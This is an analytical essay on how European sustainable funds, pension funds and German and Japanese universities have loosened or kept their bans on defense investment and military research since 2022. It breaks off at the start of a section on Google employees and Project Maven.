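At the start of 2022 the average active Article 8 fund held 0.6% of its assets in defense, and the average passive one held 0.2%. The share in Article 8 funds has therefore risen nearly to the level of ordinary funds, while the share in Article 9 funds has changed little. Eurosif, also using Morningstar's research, reports that the proportion of Article 9 funds with any defense stocks fell from 30% at the end of 2021 to around 21%. Much of that drop may be due to managers reclassifying 307 funds from Article 9 to Article 8 in late 2022, after regulators clarified what an Article 9 fund may hold.

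These figures cover the whole aerospace and defense sector, including Airbus, which mostly sells airliners, but a narrower measure of companies' military contracting shows a similar trend. Morningstar's *How ESG Funds Learned to Love Weapons* (2025) reports a 2.6-fold increase for Article 8 funds since 2022.

### How much of the rise was price

The portion of a fund invested in defense can grow without the manager buying anything, if the defense stocks the fund already owns rise faster than its other holdings. Between January 2022 and June 2025, Morningstar's index of European defense stocks gained 249%, while the broad European market gained 26%.

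Suppose a fund started with €1,000, of which €6, or 0.6%, was in defense stocks. If the manager neither bought nor sold any defense stocks, the €6 would have grown to €20.94. If the whole fund kept pace with the market, it would have grown to €1,260, and defense would make up about 1.7% of it. The actual average for active Article 8 funds was 2.5%. Rising share prices therefore account for roughly 1.1 of the 1.9 percentage point increase, and buying accounts for the remaining 0.8.

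The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The fund's defense stocks did as well as the index.
- Its managers spread any new money across the portfolio in the existing proportions.
- The same funds were in the class at both dates.

Morningstar's broad Europe index offers a rough check on the first assumption. Defense rose from 1.5% to 4.7% of that index, while the same arithmetic predicts only 4.2%. Fund managers' decisions can't explain a gap in an index, so it must have another cause, such as new share issues or differences in which companies the two indexes cover. If the defense share of the funds' original holdings grew in proportion to that of the broad index, it would have risen from 0.6% to about 1.9%, which leaves 0.6 points for buying. Buying then accounts for between a third and just under half of the rise.

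The third assumption is false, so the Article 8 average probably understates buying of defense stocks. The funds that moved down from Article 9 in late 2022 presumably held few of these stocks, which would have lowered the average.

Managers who kept their shares in arms makers as the holding grew were also making a decision, since a manager who had thought of it as a small, slightly embarrassing position could have sold.

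The 21-percentage-point fall in the share of funds with no defense stocks is better evidence of buying, because rising prices can't give a fund stocks it doesn't own. Unless the fall came from funds joining or leaving the class, managers of about a fifth of Article 8 equity funds bought into a sector they had previously left out. Bioy told Morningstar that managers had been actively buying more shares.

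### More arms makers, and more rules against them

The share of Article 8 funds with a written rule against military contracting rose from 19% in 2022 to 31% in June 2025. Among Article 9 funds, it rose from 34% to 48%. If practice had followed these rules, holdings in arms makers should have fallen.

One reason they did not is that a rule with a 10% threshold still lets in companies that do some military work. But the larger part of the answer probably lies with funds that had no rule. In early 2022, 67% of Article 8 equity funds held no defense stocks and only 19% of Article 8 funds had a written rule against contractors. So at least 48% were staying out without a rule that told them to. By June 2025 no more than 46% could have been doing so, and the number may have been as low as 15%. (The data on rules may cover a wider set of funds than the data on holdings, so this subtraction is rough.)

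Many managers seem to have avoided arms makers out of habit or caution. When that unwritten expectation weakened, some invested in them, while others wrote down an exclusion they had already been following. Disclosure rules also encouraged managers to state exclusions in their prospectuses. A forecaster who counted only the written bans would have wrongly concluded that European sustainable investors were turning against the arms industry.

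The ban on controversial weapons spread even further. The share of Article 8 funds whose prospectuses exclude them rose from 76% to 92%, level with Article 9 funds, while only 29% of Article 6 funds had such a rule. The ban barely restricts managers, because almost no listed European company makes mines, cluster munitions, or chemical or biological weapons. Excluding nuclear weapons would restrict them more, and many funds make an exception for these. Sustainalytics counts nuclear weapons as controversial, and by that definition Article 8 funds more than doubled their involvement in controversial weapons while a growing number announced that they excluded them.

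Managers can therefore apply a strict norm to a few weapons and a looser one to the rest. The strict norm may get harder to keep. Eurosif points out that Finland is leaving the treaty against landmines and that Lithuania has left the one against cluster munitions. If European companies start making these weapons again, the 92% will have to decide whether to keep the strict norm.

### Five investors that dropped bans

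The Danish pension fund PFA lifted its exclusions of large European arms companies early, in 2022, the year of the invasion. IPE reports that PFA's defense investments returned 371% over the next 34 months, compared with 38% for a world stock index. Rasmus Bessing, PFA's director of responsible investment, did not expect such gains to continue but thought Europe would keep rearming for years.

Allianz Global Investors (AllianzGI), the fund management arm of the German insurer Allianz, took much longer. In July 2021, Allianz (2021) announced that it would extend its restrictions to more kinds of controversial weapons. In October 2022 an AllianzGI analyst asked in *Defending the defensible* whether there was room for a more nuanced view of the sector (Thouement, 2022). The company opened a formal review in autumn 2024 and wrote to clients on March 27, 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allianz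 Global Investors to Drop Weapons Ban for Some ESG Funds* (2025). The letter came 37 months after the invasion and 29 months after the analyst's article.

Allianz Global Investors removed two exclusions from most of its Article 8 funds. One covered companies earning more than 10% of their revenue from military equipment and services, and the other covered companies involved in nuclear weapons within the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In *The case for defence*, it argued that both exclusions fell mainly on Western companies. Western governments buy their arms mostly from large listed companies, while some other major powers rely on state-owned ones that funds could not invest in anyway. It also called nuclear weapons a credible deterrent to large wars, and argued that Western producers can't separate them from their other business. It thought private money would have to help pay for rearmament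 because European budgets were stretched.

Allianz Global Investors' *Defence*, a set of questions and answers, said the company would not count defense holdings toward a fund's quota of sustainable investments because defense does not directly contribute to environmental or social objectives. The company kept its exclusions for Article 9 funds. It also kept those for depleted uranium and white phosphorus in both classes of fund, though no treaty bans either. The Star's *AllianzGI first ESG defence allocations likely this year* (2025) reported in June that individual portfolio managers would decide what to buy after the company had updated the prospectuses.

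Two more changes became public on April 1, 2025, five days after AllianzGI's letter. UBS Asset Management, a Swiss manager, dropped a rule that had barred its sustainable funds from investing in companies that earn more than 10% of their revenue from conventional weapons. Danske Bank's asset management arm removed about 30 defense-related companies from its exclusion lists. Bioy reports both changes but does not give either bank's reasons, writing only in general terms that managers were under pressure from clients and politicians. Insurance Journal's *Allianz Global Investors Scraps Nuclear, Military Exclusions to Back Europe Rearmament* (2025) describes the same pressure but notes that few managers had yet changed their policies.

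A shared cause is a more plausible explanation for three decisions within a week than a norm cascade. AllianzGI's review took about half a year, and UBS and Danske Bank could hardly have run theirs in five days. That spring, Donald Trump was pressing European governments to spend more on their armies, Germany announced a large increase, and defense stocks soared.

Copying peers seems to have mattered more at KPA Pension, a Swedish fund that manages pensions for local government and has more than two million customers. It had excluded the whole defense industry since the 1990s. Johan Sjöström, its head of business, told IPE that the ban had become "increasingly out of step with peers", including the public bodies whose pensions it runs, and that clients' views had changed since the invasion. KPA dropped the blanket ban after what he described as a couple of years of talks with stakeholders.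 It still excludes controversial weapons and applies its usual ESG screens to arms makers.

Returns probably made it uncomfortable to keep a ban, and whether a manager could drop it depended on what clients had signed up for. By 2025 managers without defense stocks had to explain poor returns, and RUSI calls performance perhaps the most important metric for such decisions. But AllianzGI's explanations focus on security and mention growth only in passing, and PFA moved before most of the rally in the sector. Article 9 managers missed the rally too, and still bought almost no defense stocks.

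### Whether regulators led or followed

In December 2024 Germany relaxed its ESG target-market rules. The old rules barred managers from holding companies that earned more than 10% of their revenue from military hardware (Mitra, 2025, *German ESG market shifts toward defence sector*). The new rules bar only makers of weapons that international law prohibits. According to Germany's fund association, BVI, church-affiliated managers continued to exclude defense entirely, others accepted companies with a small share of arms sales, and a third group dropped its exclusions. By June 2025 defense made up 1.3% of German Article 8 funds' assets, up from 0.8% six months earlier.

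The European Commission issued a notice on defense and sustainable finance on June 17, 2025, and published it in the EU's Official Journal on December 30. The *Commission Notice on the application of the sustainable finance framework* (2025) states that EU rules set no limits on financing any sector and that investors should judge defense companies case by case. It goes further in one sentence, stating that excluding the industry as such "would not be consistent with applicable legal framework". Taken literally, that would count against a church fund that bans all arms makers, though Eurosif reads the law as leaving investors free to invest in defense or not. The Commission also praised the industry's contribution to peace and security but, according to Eurosif, did not treat defense investments as socially sustainable by default.

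A technical change published on the same December day may have more practical effect. EU rules for climate benchmarks had required index providers to exclude "controversial weapons", a term the Commission thought left "too much uncertainty and confusion", according to MLex's *‘Controversial weapons’ clarified as ‘prohibited’ in EU green benchmarks* (2025). The new term, "prohibited weapons", covers mines, cluster munitions, and biological and chemical weapons, but not nuclear weapons. The change also affects funds with words like "sustainable" or "ESG" in their names, because EU naming guidelines require them to follow some of these benchmark exclusions. Providers of existing benchmarks had until June 30, 2026, to apply the new term, according to Elvinger Hoss' *Sustainable finance update (asset management)* (2026).

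| Date | Investors | Officials |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | PFA lifts exclusions; an AllianzGI analyst questions the company's | Plan to class defense as socially harmful fails |
| Autumn 2024 | AllianzGI starts its review | |
| December 2024 | | Germany drops the 10% limit |
| March 2025 | AllianzGI writes to clients (27th) | Commission publishes a defense white paper (19th) |
| April 2025 | News of the UBS and Danske Bank changes | |
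| June 2025 | | Commission issues its notice |
| December 2025 | | Notice and benchmark change appear in the Official Journal |

By the time the Commission issued its notice, Article 8 funds had been raising their defence holdings for three years and several large managers had changed their rules. Fund data for the rest of 2025 show no obvious jump after June. Clarity AI's *Article 8 Funds Increase Defence Exposure by Nearly 60% in One Year* (2026) puts the average Article 8 fund's exposure at 0.9% in the last quarter of 2024 and 1.42% a year later. It counts companies that produce armaments, which gives lower figures than Morningstar's. The sharpest changes began early in 2025, before the notice.

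Germany offers better evidence that regulators led the change, because its rule was a real obstacle and ended before AllianzGI acted. But AllianzGI had already begun its review that autumn. The company wrote that it had noticed changing attitudes among governments and regulators, so those attitudes may have influenced it before any rules changed. The rise in German funds is hard to attribute to the new rule because defense stocks were rising sharply in the same months.

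Officials may have mattered most by making it safer for funds to hold arms makers. Bruegel (2025), a Brussels think tank, expected the notice to ease investors' worries about their reputation. Managers also wanted to avoid surprising clients. In May 2025, a director at BaFin, the German financial regulator, urged them to be clear about adding defense stocks so that clients would not be disappointed.

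Official encouragement has done little to bring defense into Article 9 funds while the rest of the test for these funds has stayed the same. In mid-2026, Goodwin's lawyers thought that managers might remain reluctant to include defense, because weapons can harm the environment even if defending a country is a social objective. They cited trade press reports that active Article 9 funds had added few defense holdings. Eurosif, using Clarity AI's data, reports that the average Article 9 fund's share in defense rose from 0.29% in early 2024 to 0.47% at the end of 2025. The EU is negotiating a new version of the disclosure law with different fund categories, but Goodwin does not expect it to take effect before the third quarter of 2028.

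### Investors that kept or tightened their bans

In March 2026 the pension fund of Waltham Forest, a London borough, announced that it would divest completely from defense. In 2024 it had provisionally decided to sell its holdings in companies that get 5% or more of their revenue from arms. The council then asked its investment advisers what this would cost, and they found no significant financial harm. IPE reports that, because of this finding, the fund did not have to consult its members. Johar Khan, who chairs the pension committee, called it "a moment of real pride" and promised to push for more exclusions.

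Candriam, a European asset manager, kept its thresholds of 10% or, for stricter funds, 3%. Corporate Knights reports that the company considers the industry too complex and opaque, with risks of corruption and human rights abuses in its supply chains. Ketan Patel, who runs the investment firm Greater Pacific Capital, objected that nobody can produce weapons for one just war alone. The companies that arm Ukraine also sell elsewhere. KLP, a large Norwegian pension company, acted on that concern when it sold its holdings in Oshkosh and ThyssenKrupp over equipment that the Israeli army used in Gaza. Its rule concerns serious breaches of international law, so it could keep holding other arms makers.

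The two sides disagree partly about what exclusions do. AllianzGI argues that private funds will have to help finance rearmament. Eurosif replies, on behalf of many investors, that this is the job of governments, and that funds mostly buy existing shares from other investors. Such purchases can lower a company's cost of capital, but they don't fund new factories. RUSI reached a similar view in a paper that favors growth in the defense industry. It found that ESG rules and funds had little effect on arms makers' access to capital, and blamed uncertain government orders, export controls and cautious banks instead. If RUSI is right, critics overstate the harm exclusions do, and investors who drop them help Europe's defense less than their announcements suggest.

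In 2025 the Church of England's two investing bodies changed their defense policies in opposite directions after its ethics committee gave them new guidance. The £3.2 billion pension fund cut its defense threshold from 10% of a company's revenue to 5%. The Church Commissioners, who run the endowment, softened theirs and now consider what a company sells and to whom. Both bodies belong to the same church and received the same guidance in the same year, so neither the guidance nor the war can explain the difference. It presumably comes from their own trustees, beneficiaries or staff.

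AkademikerPension, a Danish fund, treats companies linked to nuclear weapons differently depending on the country. It lifted exclusions on nine companies with links to nuclear weapons in Europe, and in March 2026 it blacklisted four others over possible work on American and Chinese nuclear programs.

Meanwhile, money has been flowing to funds that make no such choices. The number of funds that specialize in defense nearly doubled to 30 by the end of 2025, and by the end of February 2026 they held a record €29.5 billion. Across all sectors, Morningstar (2026) found that Article 6 funds took in about €129 billion in the third quarter of 2026, around three-quarters of net inflows, while Article 9 funds had lost €8.4 billion over twelve months. Defense may be a minor reason among many for avoiding sustainable funds, but managers who are losing customers are less willing to keep rules that reduce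 returns.

### Norway's oil fund

Norway's government fund, the largest sovereign wealth fund in the world, invests the country's oil and gas revenue and owns stakes in more than 7,000 companies. For years it has refused to hold companies that produce nuclear weapons, including Airbus, BAE Systems, Lockheed Martin and Safran. In February 2026 Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs the fund, reported that its product-based exclusions had reduced the cumulative return on its equity benchmark by about 3.51 percentage points, mostly because of weapons. That comes to 0.04 points a year. The loss is far smaller than one might expect from PFA's 371%, because arms makers are a small part of the world's stock market.

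The review of this policy grew out of the war in Gaza. In 2025 the fund was criticized for owning shares in Israeli companies involved in the destruction of Gaza, and it sold them. Parliament then began to worry that the fund's Council on Ethics would recommend selling Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft because they provide services to the Israeli government. GlobalCapital's *Norway faces up to the price of principles* puts the fund's holdings in the three at $103 billion, out of $1.9 trillion. On November 4, 2025, parliament suspended the Council and asked the government to review the ethical framework, as the finance minister later explained in the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *UN Working Group on the issue of human rights and transnational corporations*. The government appointed a committee to do this three days later, according to the committee's official website, the Norwegian government's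 *Utvalg som skal vurdere det etiske rammeverket for Statens pensjonsfond utland* (2026).

In its report of October 15, 2026, the committee proposed keeping the ban on nuclear weapons producers but exempting companies from nuclear-armed states that have joined the NPT and are allied with Norway. This would let American, British and French companies back in. According to *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), from the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH), the Council on Ethics would still judge whether a company poses a risk of serious ethical breaches, but it would no longer recommend what to do. Norges Bank would decide, and would normally try to influence the company before selling.

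Jens Stoltenberg, the finance minister and a former head of NATO, had asked for the review. He called it a paradox that Norway relies on NATO's nuclear deterrent while its fund can't invest in the companies that make the deterrent credible. *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (News in English, 2026) reports that the Greens called the proposal "completely crazy" and that the Socialist Left, the Liberals and the leader of Labour's youth wing also objected. The right-wing Progress Party welcomed it, and the Conservatives thought it a good starting point. Labour governs without a majority and needs the Greens and the Socialist Left to pass its budget. The prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, promised a consultation before the government makes its own proposal. IPE expects a final decision in 2027, five years after PFA changed its policy.

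## Universities: self-imposed bans, defense money and new laws

Norway's parliament can rewrite the oil fund's ethical rules because the state owns the money, but governments have less say over what professors study. After the Second World War, in which German and Japanese scientists had worked for their countries' armies, many universities in both countries adopted rules against military research. Both governments now want universities to take part in it. Bavaria's parliament has forbidden universities to ban military research, and Japan's defense ministry offers them grants. Japanese universities mostly stayed away from that money for years, but their applications rose from 11 in 2022 to 291 in 2026.

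### What a civil clause commits a university to

A civil clause commits a university or laboratory to doing research only for civilian and peaceful purposes. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (Altmann, Amaldi et al., 2025) traces the German clauses back to the Allied occupation. Altmann and colleagues, mostly physicists, campaign to keep the clauses. Berlin's technical college had contributed to the V2, the rocket that Germany fired at London and Antwerp. When the college reopened in 1946 as the Technical University of Berlin, the occupying powers banned military research there. In 1956 the West German government, under Allied pressure, committed a new nuclear research center in Karlsruhe to peaceful aims.

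Universities later began to adopt clauses on their own initiative. In 1986 the academic senate of the University of Bremen rejected any part in research with military uses or aims, and asked the university's members to refuse topics and money that could serve armaments. Around 2010, students protesting against tuition fees took up the issue, because a university short of money might have to open itself to the military. Altmann and colleagues count more than 70 universities and research institutions with clauses. Most adopted them after long discussions among researchers, students and administrators, and Frankfurt's students voted on their university's clause.

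How binding a clause is depends on its legal form. Some are part of state law or a university's statutes, while others are voluntary declarations that work more like appeals. All of them are subject to Article 5 of the German constitution, which guarantees freedom of research. A joint committee of the German Research Foundation, the country's main research funder, and the national academy Leopoldina has warned that some clauses may violate that article. A professor barred from taking an army grant might therefore have a legal case against her university.

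For a long time the clauses probably cost universities little money, because hardly anyone was offering them funding for military research. As late as 2020, the federal research ministry said it funded only civilian research. The defense ministry has funded military research since the mid-1950s, but at places like the Fraunhofer Society, a large applied research organization. The number of clauses is therefore weak evidence of how strong the norm was.

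### Pressure on the clauses after 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine, officials and advisers began to argue against this separation of civilian and military money. In 2022 Germany's academy of engineering proposed a bigger role for science in military research, though it cautioned that this could harm the country's reputation as a peaceful nation. In March 2024 the research ministry called for funding incentives to bring civilian and military institutions together. The same year, the government's expert commission on research and innovation proposed ending the separation altogether. The federal coalition formed in 2025 changed the ministry's commitment to civilian research. The German Rectors' Conference, which represents the universities, objected that money for civilian research might go to dual-use projects, which have both civilian and military applications.

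In June 2024 the directors of DESY, a particle accelerator center in Hamburg, asked whether its restriction to peaceful research was still appropriate. Opponents started a petition shortly afterwards.

Universities then diverged, according to *Defence Research in European Universities* (Rees, 2026). Rees, who is responsible for research at University College London, wrote the paper for the League of European Research Universities, a network of 24 institutions. He reports that several German universities have revisited or formally abandoned their clauses under political pressure, and that others are still arguing about theirs. The University of Kassel has weakened its clause, while the Academy of Media Arts in Cologne adopted a new one in 2024. European sustainable funds have split similarly, as some have bought shares in arms makers while others have put their exclusions in writing.

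### Bavaria forbids the clauses

In July 2024, 29 months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Bavaria's parliament passed a law to promote the Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces. A trade union and many individuals challenged it in February 2025 through a Popularklage, a complaint that anyone may bring against a Bavarian law. The state's constitutional court ruled on March 3, 2026, with different outcomes for different provisions.

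| Provision | Decision |
|---|---|
| Universities should cooperate with the Bundeswehr | Compatible with the Bavarian constitution |
| Universities must cooperate if the state's science ministry, at the Bundeswehr's request, finds it necessary for national security | Void |
| Research results may also serve military purposes of Germany or its NATO allies, and civil clauses are not allowed | Complaint inadmissible, so the provision stays in force |
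| Schools work with the Bundeswehr's youth officers, and its career advisers may attend careers events | Compatible with the Bavarian constitution |

Bavaria's constitutional court ruled in its *Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 3. März 2026* (2026) that the state had no power to make universities cooperate with the Bundeswehr, because Germany's constitution reserves defense legislation to the federal parliament. A duty that the Bundeswehr can trigger on national security grounds clearly concerns defense, whereas a general request to cooperate is ordinary university law. The court also found that the duty noticeably intruded on universities' academic freedom. It did not decide whether a federal law imposing the same duty would be acceptable.

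The ban on civil clauses stayed in force without a full review, because the judges found that the complainants had not shown how it might violate a fundamental right. In the court's view, individual researchers lose nothing, since they can still confine themselves to civilian work and the ban protects them from restrictions by their university. The judges also held that universities can't defend civil clauses on grounds of academic freedom, because the clauses rule out some research.

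The remaining issue was the universities' right to govern themselves. The court acknowledged that the ban limits what they can write in their statutes, but at most a university or faculty could complain about that, and none had joined the case. A Bavarian university could still bring the complaint, though it would have to challenge the state that funds it.

The state government called the provision a "ban on a ban". It argued that universities may not prohibit military research outright but may still name civilian research as their main focus. On that reading, in practice, a university can no longer stop a professor who wants to work with the Bundeswehr. The court also interpreted the sentence about research results narrowly. Under its interpretation, a university cannot use a civil clause to stop inventors from passing on their own findings, but the military is not entitled to take them.

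The link to the war is unusually clear here because, unlike many changes of stance, this one left a record. When the government explained the bill to parliament, it cited the change in security policy that followed Russia's attack, and it repeated the argument in court.

### Japan: three refusals and a new fund

Japanese universities had no civil clauses like those in Germany, and their norm against military research rested largely on the Science Council of Japan. The government founded the Council, the national academy, in 1949 to advise it and to represent the country's scientists. In 1950, out of remorse for scientists' cooperation with the war effort, the Council pledged never to take part in research for war. It repeated the pledge in 1967, this time referring to research for military purposes. It had no power to enforce either pledge at universities.

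In 2015 Japan's Acquisition, Technology and Logistics Agency, part of the defense ministry, opened a fund for basic research that might later be useful for defense equipment. According to Altmann and colleagues, the ministry had never funded university projects directly before. Members of the Science Council of Japan debated the fund for months. In the Council's *Statement on Research for Military Security* (2017), they reaffirmed the two earlier pledges and objected that agency officials, instead of outside experts, supervised ongoing projects. They feared that the government would interfere with the direction of research and keep results secret.

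The Council asked each university to set up a system for reviewing proposals that might serve military purposes. This left each university to decide whether to take the money, and some, such as Shinshu University in Nagano, refused to let their researchers apply.

The agency rejects the criticism. In its guide to the 2026 call (2026), it wrote that outside experts choose the projects, ministry staff do not intervene in the content of the research, and researchers may publish their results. Both sides may be right about the procedure, because the agency was describing how it selects projects, while the Council was worried about who supervises them afterwards.

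Japan's Ministry of Defense (2025) published the number of applications for every year up to 2025. J-CAST News (2026), a Japanese news site, reported the 2026 figures, which came from the defense minister, Shinjiro Koizumi. "Universities" here includes technical colleges and research institutes that universities share.

| Year | Budget (billion yen) | Applications from universities | All other applications | Universities' share |
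|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.3 | 58 | 51 | 53% |
| 2016 | 0.6 | 23 | 21 | 52% |
| 2017 | 11.0 | 22 | 82 | 21% |
| 2018 | 10.1 | 12 | 61 | 16% |
| 2019 | 10.1 | 9 | 92 | 9% |
| 2020 | 9.5 | 9 | 111 | 8% |
| 2021 | 10.1 | 12 | 79 | 13% |
| 2022 | 10.1 | 11 | 91 | 11% |
| 2023 | 11.2 | 23 | 96 | 19% |
| 2024 | 10.4 | 44 | 159 | 22% |
| 2025 | 11.4 | 123 | 217 | 36% |
| 2026 | about 12.9 | 291 | 269 | 52% |

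The 2017 figures are better evidence of a norm against military research than the steep fall in university applications in 2016, when applications from companies and public institutes fell just as steeply, by about 60%. In 2017 the budget grew eighteenfold, and the other applicants sent in almost four times as many proposals as the year before, while universities sent in 22, down from 23. If university proposals had grown at the same rate as the others, there would have been about 90.

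The Council issued its statement in March of that year. University applications kept falling, to nine in 2019 and 2020, while those from other applicants mostly increased. The wide gap that opened that year suggests that the statement, or the debate around it, held universities back, though companies may also have been better placed to use the larger budget.

Between 2022 and 2026, proposals from universities rose 26-fold, while those from other applicants tripled. The universities' share is back where it stood in 2015 and 2016. Universities led 30 of the 47 projects the agency picked in 2026, up from 20 of 49 a year earlier. The Communist Party newspaper Shimbun Akahata (2026), which opposes the fund, counted 19 universities among the winners. Eleven, including Nagoya, Osaka and Keio, had never won before.

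### What could explain the surge

A bigger fund can't explain the increase. The budget rose by 13% between 2022 and 2025, while university applications rose elevenfold.

Tight budgets explain why universities want defense money better than they explain why universities started asking for it in 2023. *Universities and Military Research* (2026), an editorial in the Nagano newspaper Shinano Mainichi Shimbun, compared the government's treatment of universities to starving out a castle under siege. State grants to national universities have declined since 2004, when the government turned the universities into corporations. But the grants were also declining in 2019, when universities submitted only nine applications. Times Higher Education's *Japanese universities ‘cautiously commit’ to defence research* (2026) names both financial pressure and geopolitical instability. The long decline in funding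 may have mattered mainly because it made universities quick to respond once the norm against military research loosened.

The Council's stance may have loosened in 2022, when it told the government that advanced research could no longer be divided simply into dual-use and other research. Misato Matsuoka of Teikyo University thinks the Council has been more measured on dual-use technology since then, according to the South China Morning Post, as relayed by the Russian broadcaster Vesti (2026). The 2023 funding call was the first to bring a clear rise in university applications, though only from 11 to 23. Shinshu University did not drop its ban until November 2025, more than three years after the Council's statement.

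The government's reform of the Council came too late to have started the surge. Odanaka (2025), in *Science for Society, Yes, but How?*, dates the dispute to October 2020, when the governing Liberal Democratic Party set up a team to draft changes that would make the Council's advice more useful to policymakers. Parliament passed the law in June 2025, and the Council changed from a government body to a corporation in October 2026. The party presented this as a way to make the Council independent. Odanaka, an officer of the Council, argues that it makes the Council less independent, because the government has a reason to supervise a corporation that depends mostly on public funds.

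The Shinano Mainichi Shimbun blames the 2017 statement for the political pressure on the Council, and the Council's weakening for the rise in applications. The dates fit the second claim only loosely, because the 2025 call closed on May 21, before the law passed, and researchers had already submitted their 2026 proposals when the Council changed its status. The five years of pressure before the law may have had more effect than the law itself, since a Council fighting over its own future was unlikely to issue a fourth refusal.

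Fear of war is harder to test as a cause. Russia invaded Ukraine in the same year the Council softened its position, so yearly figures can't separate the effects of the two. Companies faced the same security situation and only tripled their applications, but unlike universities, they had no norm against defense work to give up.

The agency also made its grants easier to accept. In 2025 it began offering subsidies for research that institutions run themselves, alongside the research it commissions. In 2026 it added medicine to its research fields, including the treatment of wounds and post-traumatic stress. The subsidies partly address the Council's old complaint about who supervises the work, and few people object to research on treating wounds.

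University applications rose by 79 in the first of these years and by 168 in the second, far more than in any earlier year. The Russian news agency Sputnik (2026), relaying the Japanese agency Kyodo, quotes a ministry official who credited the ministry's promotion of the fund. Of the 47 projects in 2026, 14 were subsidies and 11 were medical, the largest theme.

Most likely, the norm weakened after 2022 and the agency then offered grants on easier terms to universities that needed the money. There may also be a norm cascade, in which universities apply because others do. Applications have roughly doubled or nearly tripled every year since 2022, which could reflect copying. But individual researchers write the proposals, so a few universities that lifted their bans could account for much of the rise. Documents in which universities cite one another's decisions would be better evidence of a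 cascade. Koizumi has written that the attitude of academics toward defense has clearly changed.

### Clean hands or critical engagement

Rees thinks that European universities can't settle their dispute about defense research with better procedures, because the two sides disagree about what a university is for. Supporters of the position he calls "clean hands" hold that a university can study weapons without building them, and that this distance lets it criticize the state. They point to universities that lost their autonomy by serving armies. Supporters of "critical engagement" reply that "abstention is itself a form of complicity". They argue that somebody will do the work anyway and that universities can bring ethical reflection to it. Rees's example is research on verifying that an autonomous system behaves as intended, which one side would call an ethical duty and the other would call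 corrupting.

Altmann and colleagues make a mostly practical case for doing only peaceful research, which allows a laboratory to cooperate with almost anyone. DESY ran experiments with Soviet, American and Japanese physicists and regularly invites international committees to review its work. Military secrecy would put such cooperation and review at risk. A civil clause also gives a German institute one standard to apply to partners in China, Turkey, Iran, Israel and the United States, whereas the Dutch universities that suspended agreements over Gaza had to judge each Israeli partner separately.

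The group also disputes the Bavarian idea of academic freedom. It argues that freedom requires more than not being interfered with by the state or the university, because researchers who can't fund their work without army money are not free to refuse it.

Recent history weakens the argument about cooperation. The founding convention of CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, bars it from work for military requirements, yet its council decided in 2023 not to renew agreements with Russian and Belarusian institutes. Altmann and colleagues deplore the decision. It shows that a civilian laboratory can lose partners over a war in which it plays no part, although a laboratory with military contracts would presumably have lost them sooner.

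The case for engagement starts with the individual researcher, whom the Bavarian judges also put first, and then turns to the needs of defense. Bavaria's government told the court that the country can't defend itself against outside threats unless universities pass on their knowledge and train specialists. Rees notes that export control law lists certain technologies precisely, so a university can follow it. But defense planners are interested in a much wider range of subjects, from quantum computing to behavioral psychology, and no law specifies which of these are military. Rees thinks flat prohibitions become incoherent across this wider range. A university that takes civilian money for research on AI safety but turns down the defense ministry's money for identical work may be making only a symbolic gesture.

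His argument is strong against a clause that bans subjects but weaker against the Japanese Council's complaint, which concerned supervision and secrecy. Nobody can predict how a new alloy will be used in twenty years, but anyone can find out who pays for it, who must approve publications and who may classify the results. Rees reports that funders usually decide what to classify, and can do so after the researchers have finished the work. He also warns that projects under the European Defence Fund, the EU's program for military research, often keep their results from the public. A university could therefore drop its ban on military subjects and still refuse any contract that limits publication.

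People who think universities should refuse military work to keep their hands clean also don't need to show that refusing stops the weapons. The missile work that MIT gave up in the Vietnam years continued without the university, as supporters of engagement would expect, but MIT was no longer responsible for it.

Rees also describes a Nordic approach that avoids the choice. Finland and Sweden prepare the whole of society to withstand a crisis, and universities contribute mostly by educating people and keeping research going. Finnish universities complain less about military influence on their research than about officials who overlook how much security depends on open science. The paper was among the documents for a University of Copenhagen board meeting in June 2026.

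### Why defense money is hard to give up

Once a university has accepted defense money, stopping is harder than refusing would have been. Rees calls this path dependence. Defense research needs secure rooms, staff with security clearances and administrators who know the rules, and the university puts all of this in place for the first contracts. The people who work there then depend on the next contract and have good reasons to argue for it in the senate. To leave, the university has to dismiss them, write off the rooms and explain itself to its partners. Rees asks whether it can still choose freely at that point.

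Japan's fund illustrates how this might work. Its largest grants provide up to 2 billion yen over five years, according to the agency's poster for the fund. Suppose a laboratory uses one to hire ten researchers to study how heat damages metal. In the fifth year the money runs out, and the agency next seeks proposals for turbine blades for fighter jets. At the start, the laboratory could have declined without harming anyone. Declining now would mean letting ten people go, and the research would hardly change if the laboratory accepted.

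Rees describes the same drift from project to project. A university accepts money for cybersecurity or pandemic preparedness, and each renewal emphasizes defense a little more. No single step looks like a change of policy, so nobody calls a vote. A university can also drift while keeping its ban. It may license an invention to a company, or help its researchers found one, and the company's best customers may later turn out to be armies.

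Foreign partners, like funding, can keep an institution from changing its stance. Many foreign scientists use DESY's machines, and they would lose out if it took up military work, just as a defense laboratory's staff would if it gave up such work. Research universities with many international partners may therefore keep civil clauses longer than those with few. Rees expects the pressure to accept military work to grow for all of them, because European defense budgets are rising faster than budgets for civilian research.

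Since 2020 the Japanese government has also paid for "bridging" research, which moves promising results, including those from the university fund, closer to use in equipment. Globe (2026), a Chinese magazine critical of Japan's rearmament, describes this as a continuous chain from basic science to weapons. The ministry insists that the fund supports only basic research. But in November 2026 Shimbun Akahata reported that the ministry plans a new program, starting in fiscal year 2027, to commission universities to do research for weapons development. It is seeking money for the program in that year's budget.

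## What employees can change, and when they lose influence

Researchers who depend on defense contracts tend to defend them. Most software engineers work on civilian products, and some protest when their employer takes on military work. In 2018, Google employees got the company to give up a Pentagon project about three months after it became public. In 2026, they tried to stop a much broader agreement with the Pentagon, but Google signed it.

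### Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven to analyze drone video with AI. Employees who objected described Google's part as a surveillance engine that detected vehicles and other objects, tracked their movements and passed the results to the Defense Department. Google described a small, "non-offensive" deal to supply open-source software that flagged images for people to review. Both descriptions could be accurate. The main steps were:

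- Around September 2017, Google began work under an 18-month contract.
- In early March 2018, Google told the news site Gizmodo that the technology was for non-offensive uses only. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, assured worried staff that it would not fly drones or launch weapons.
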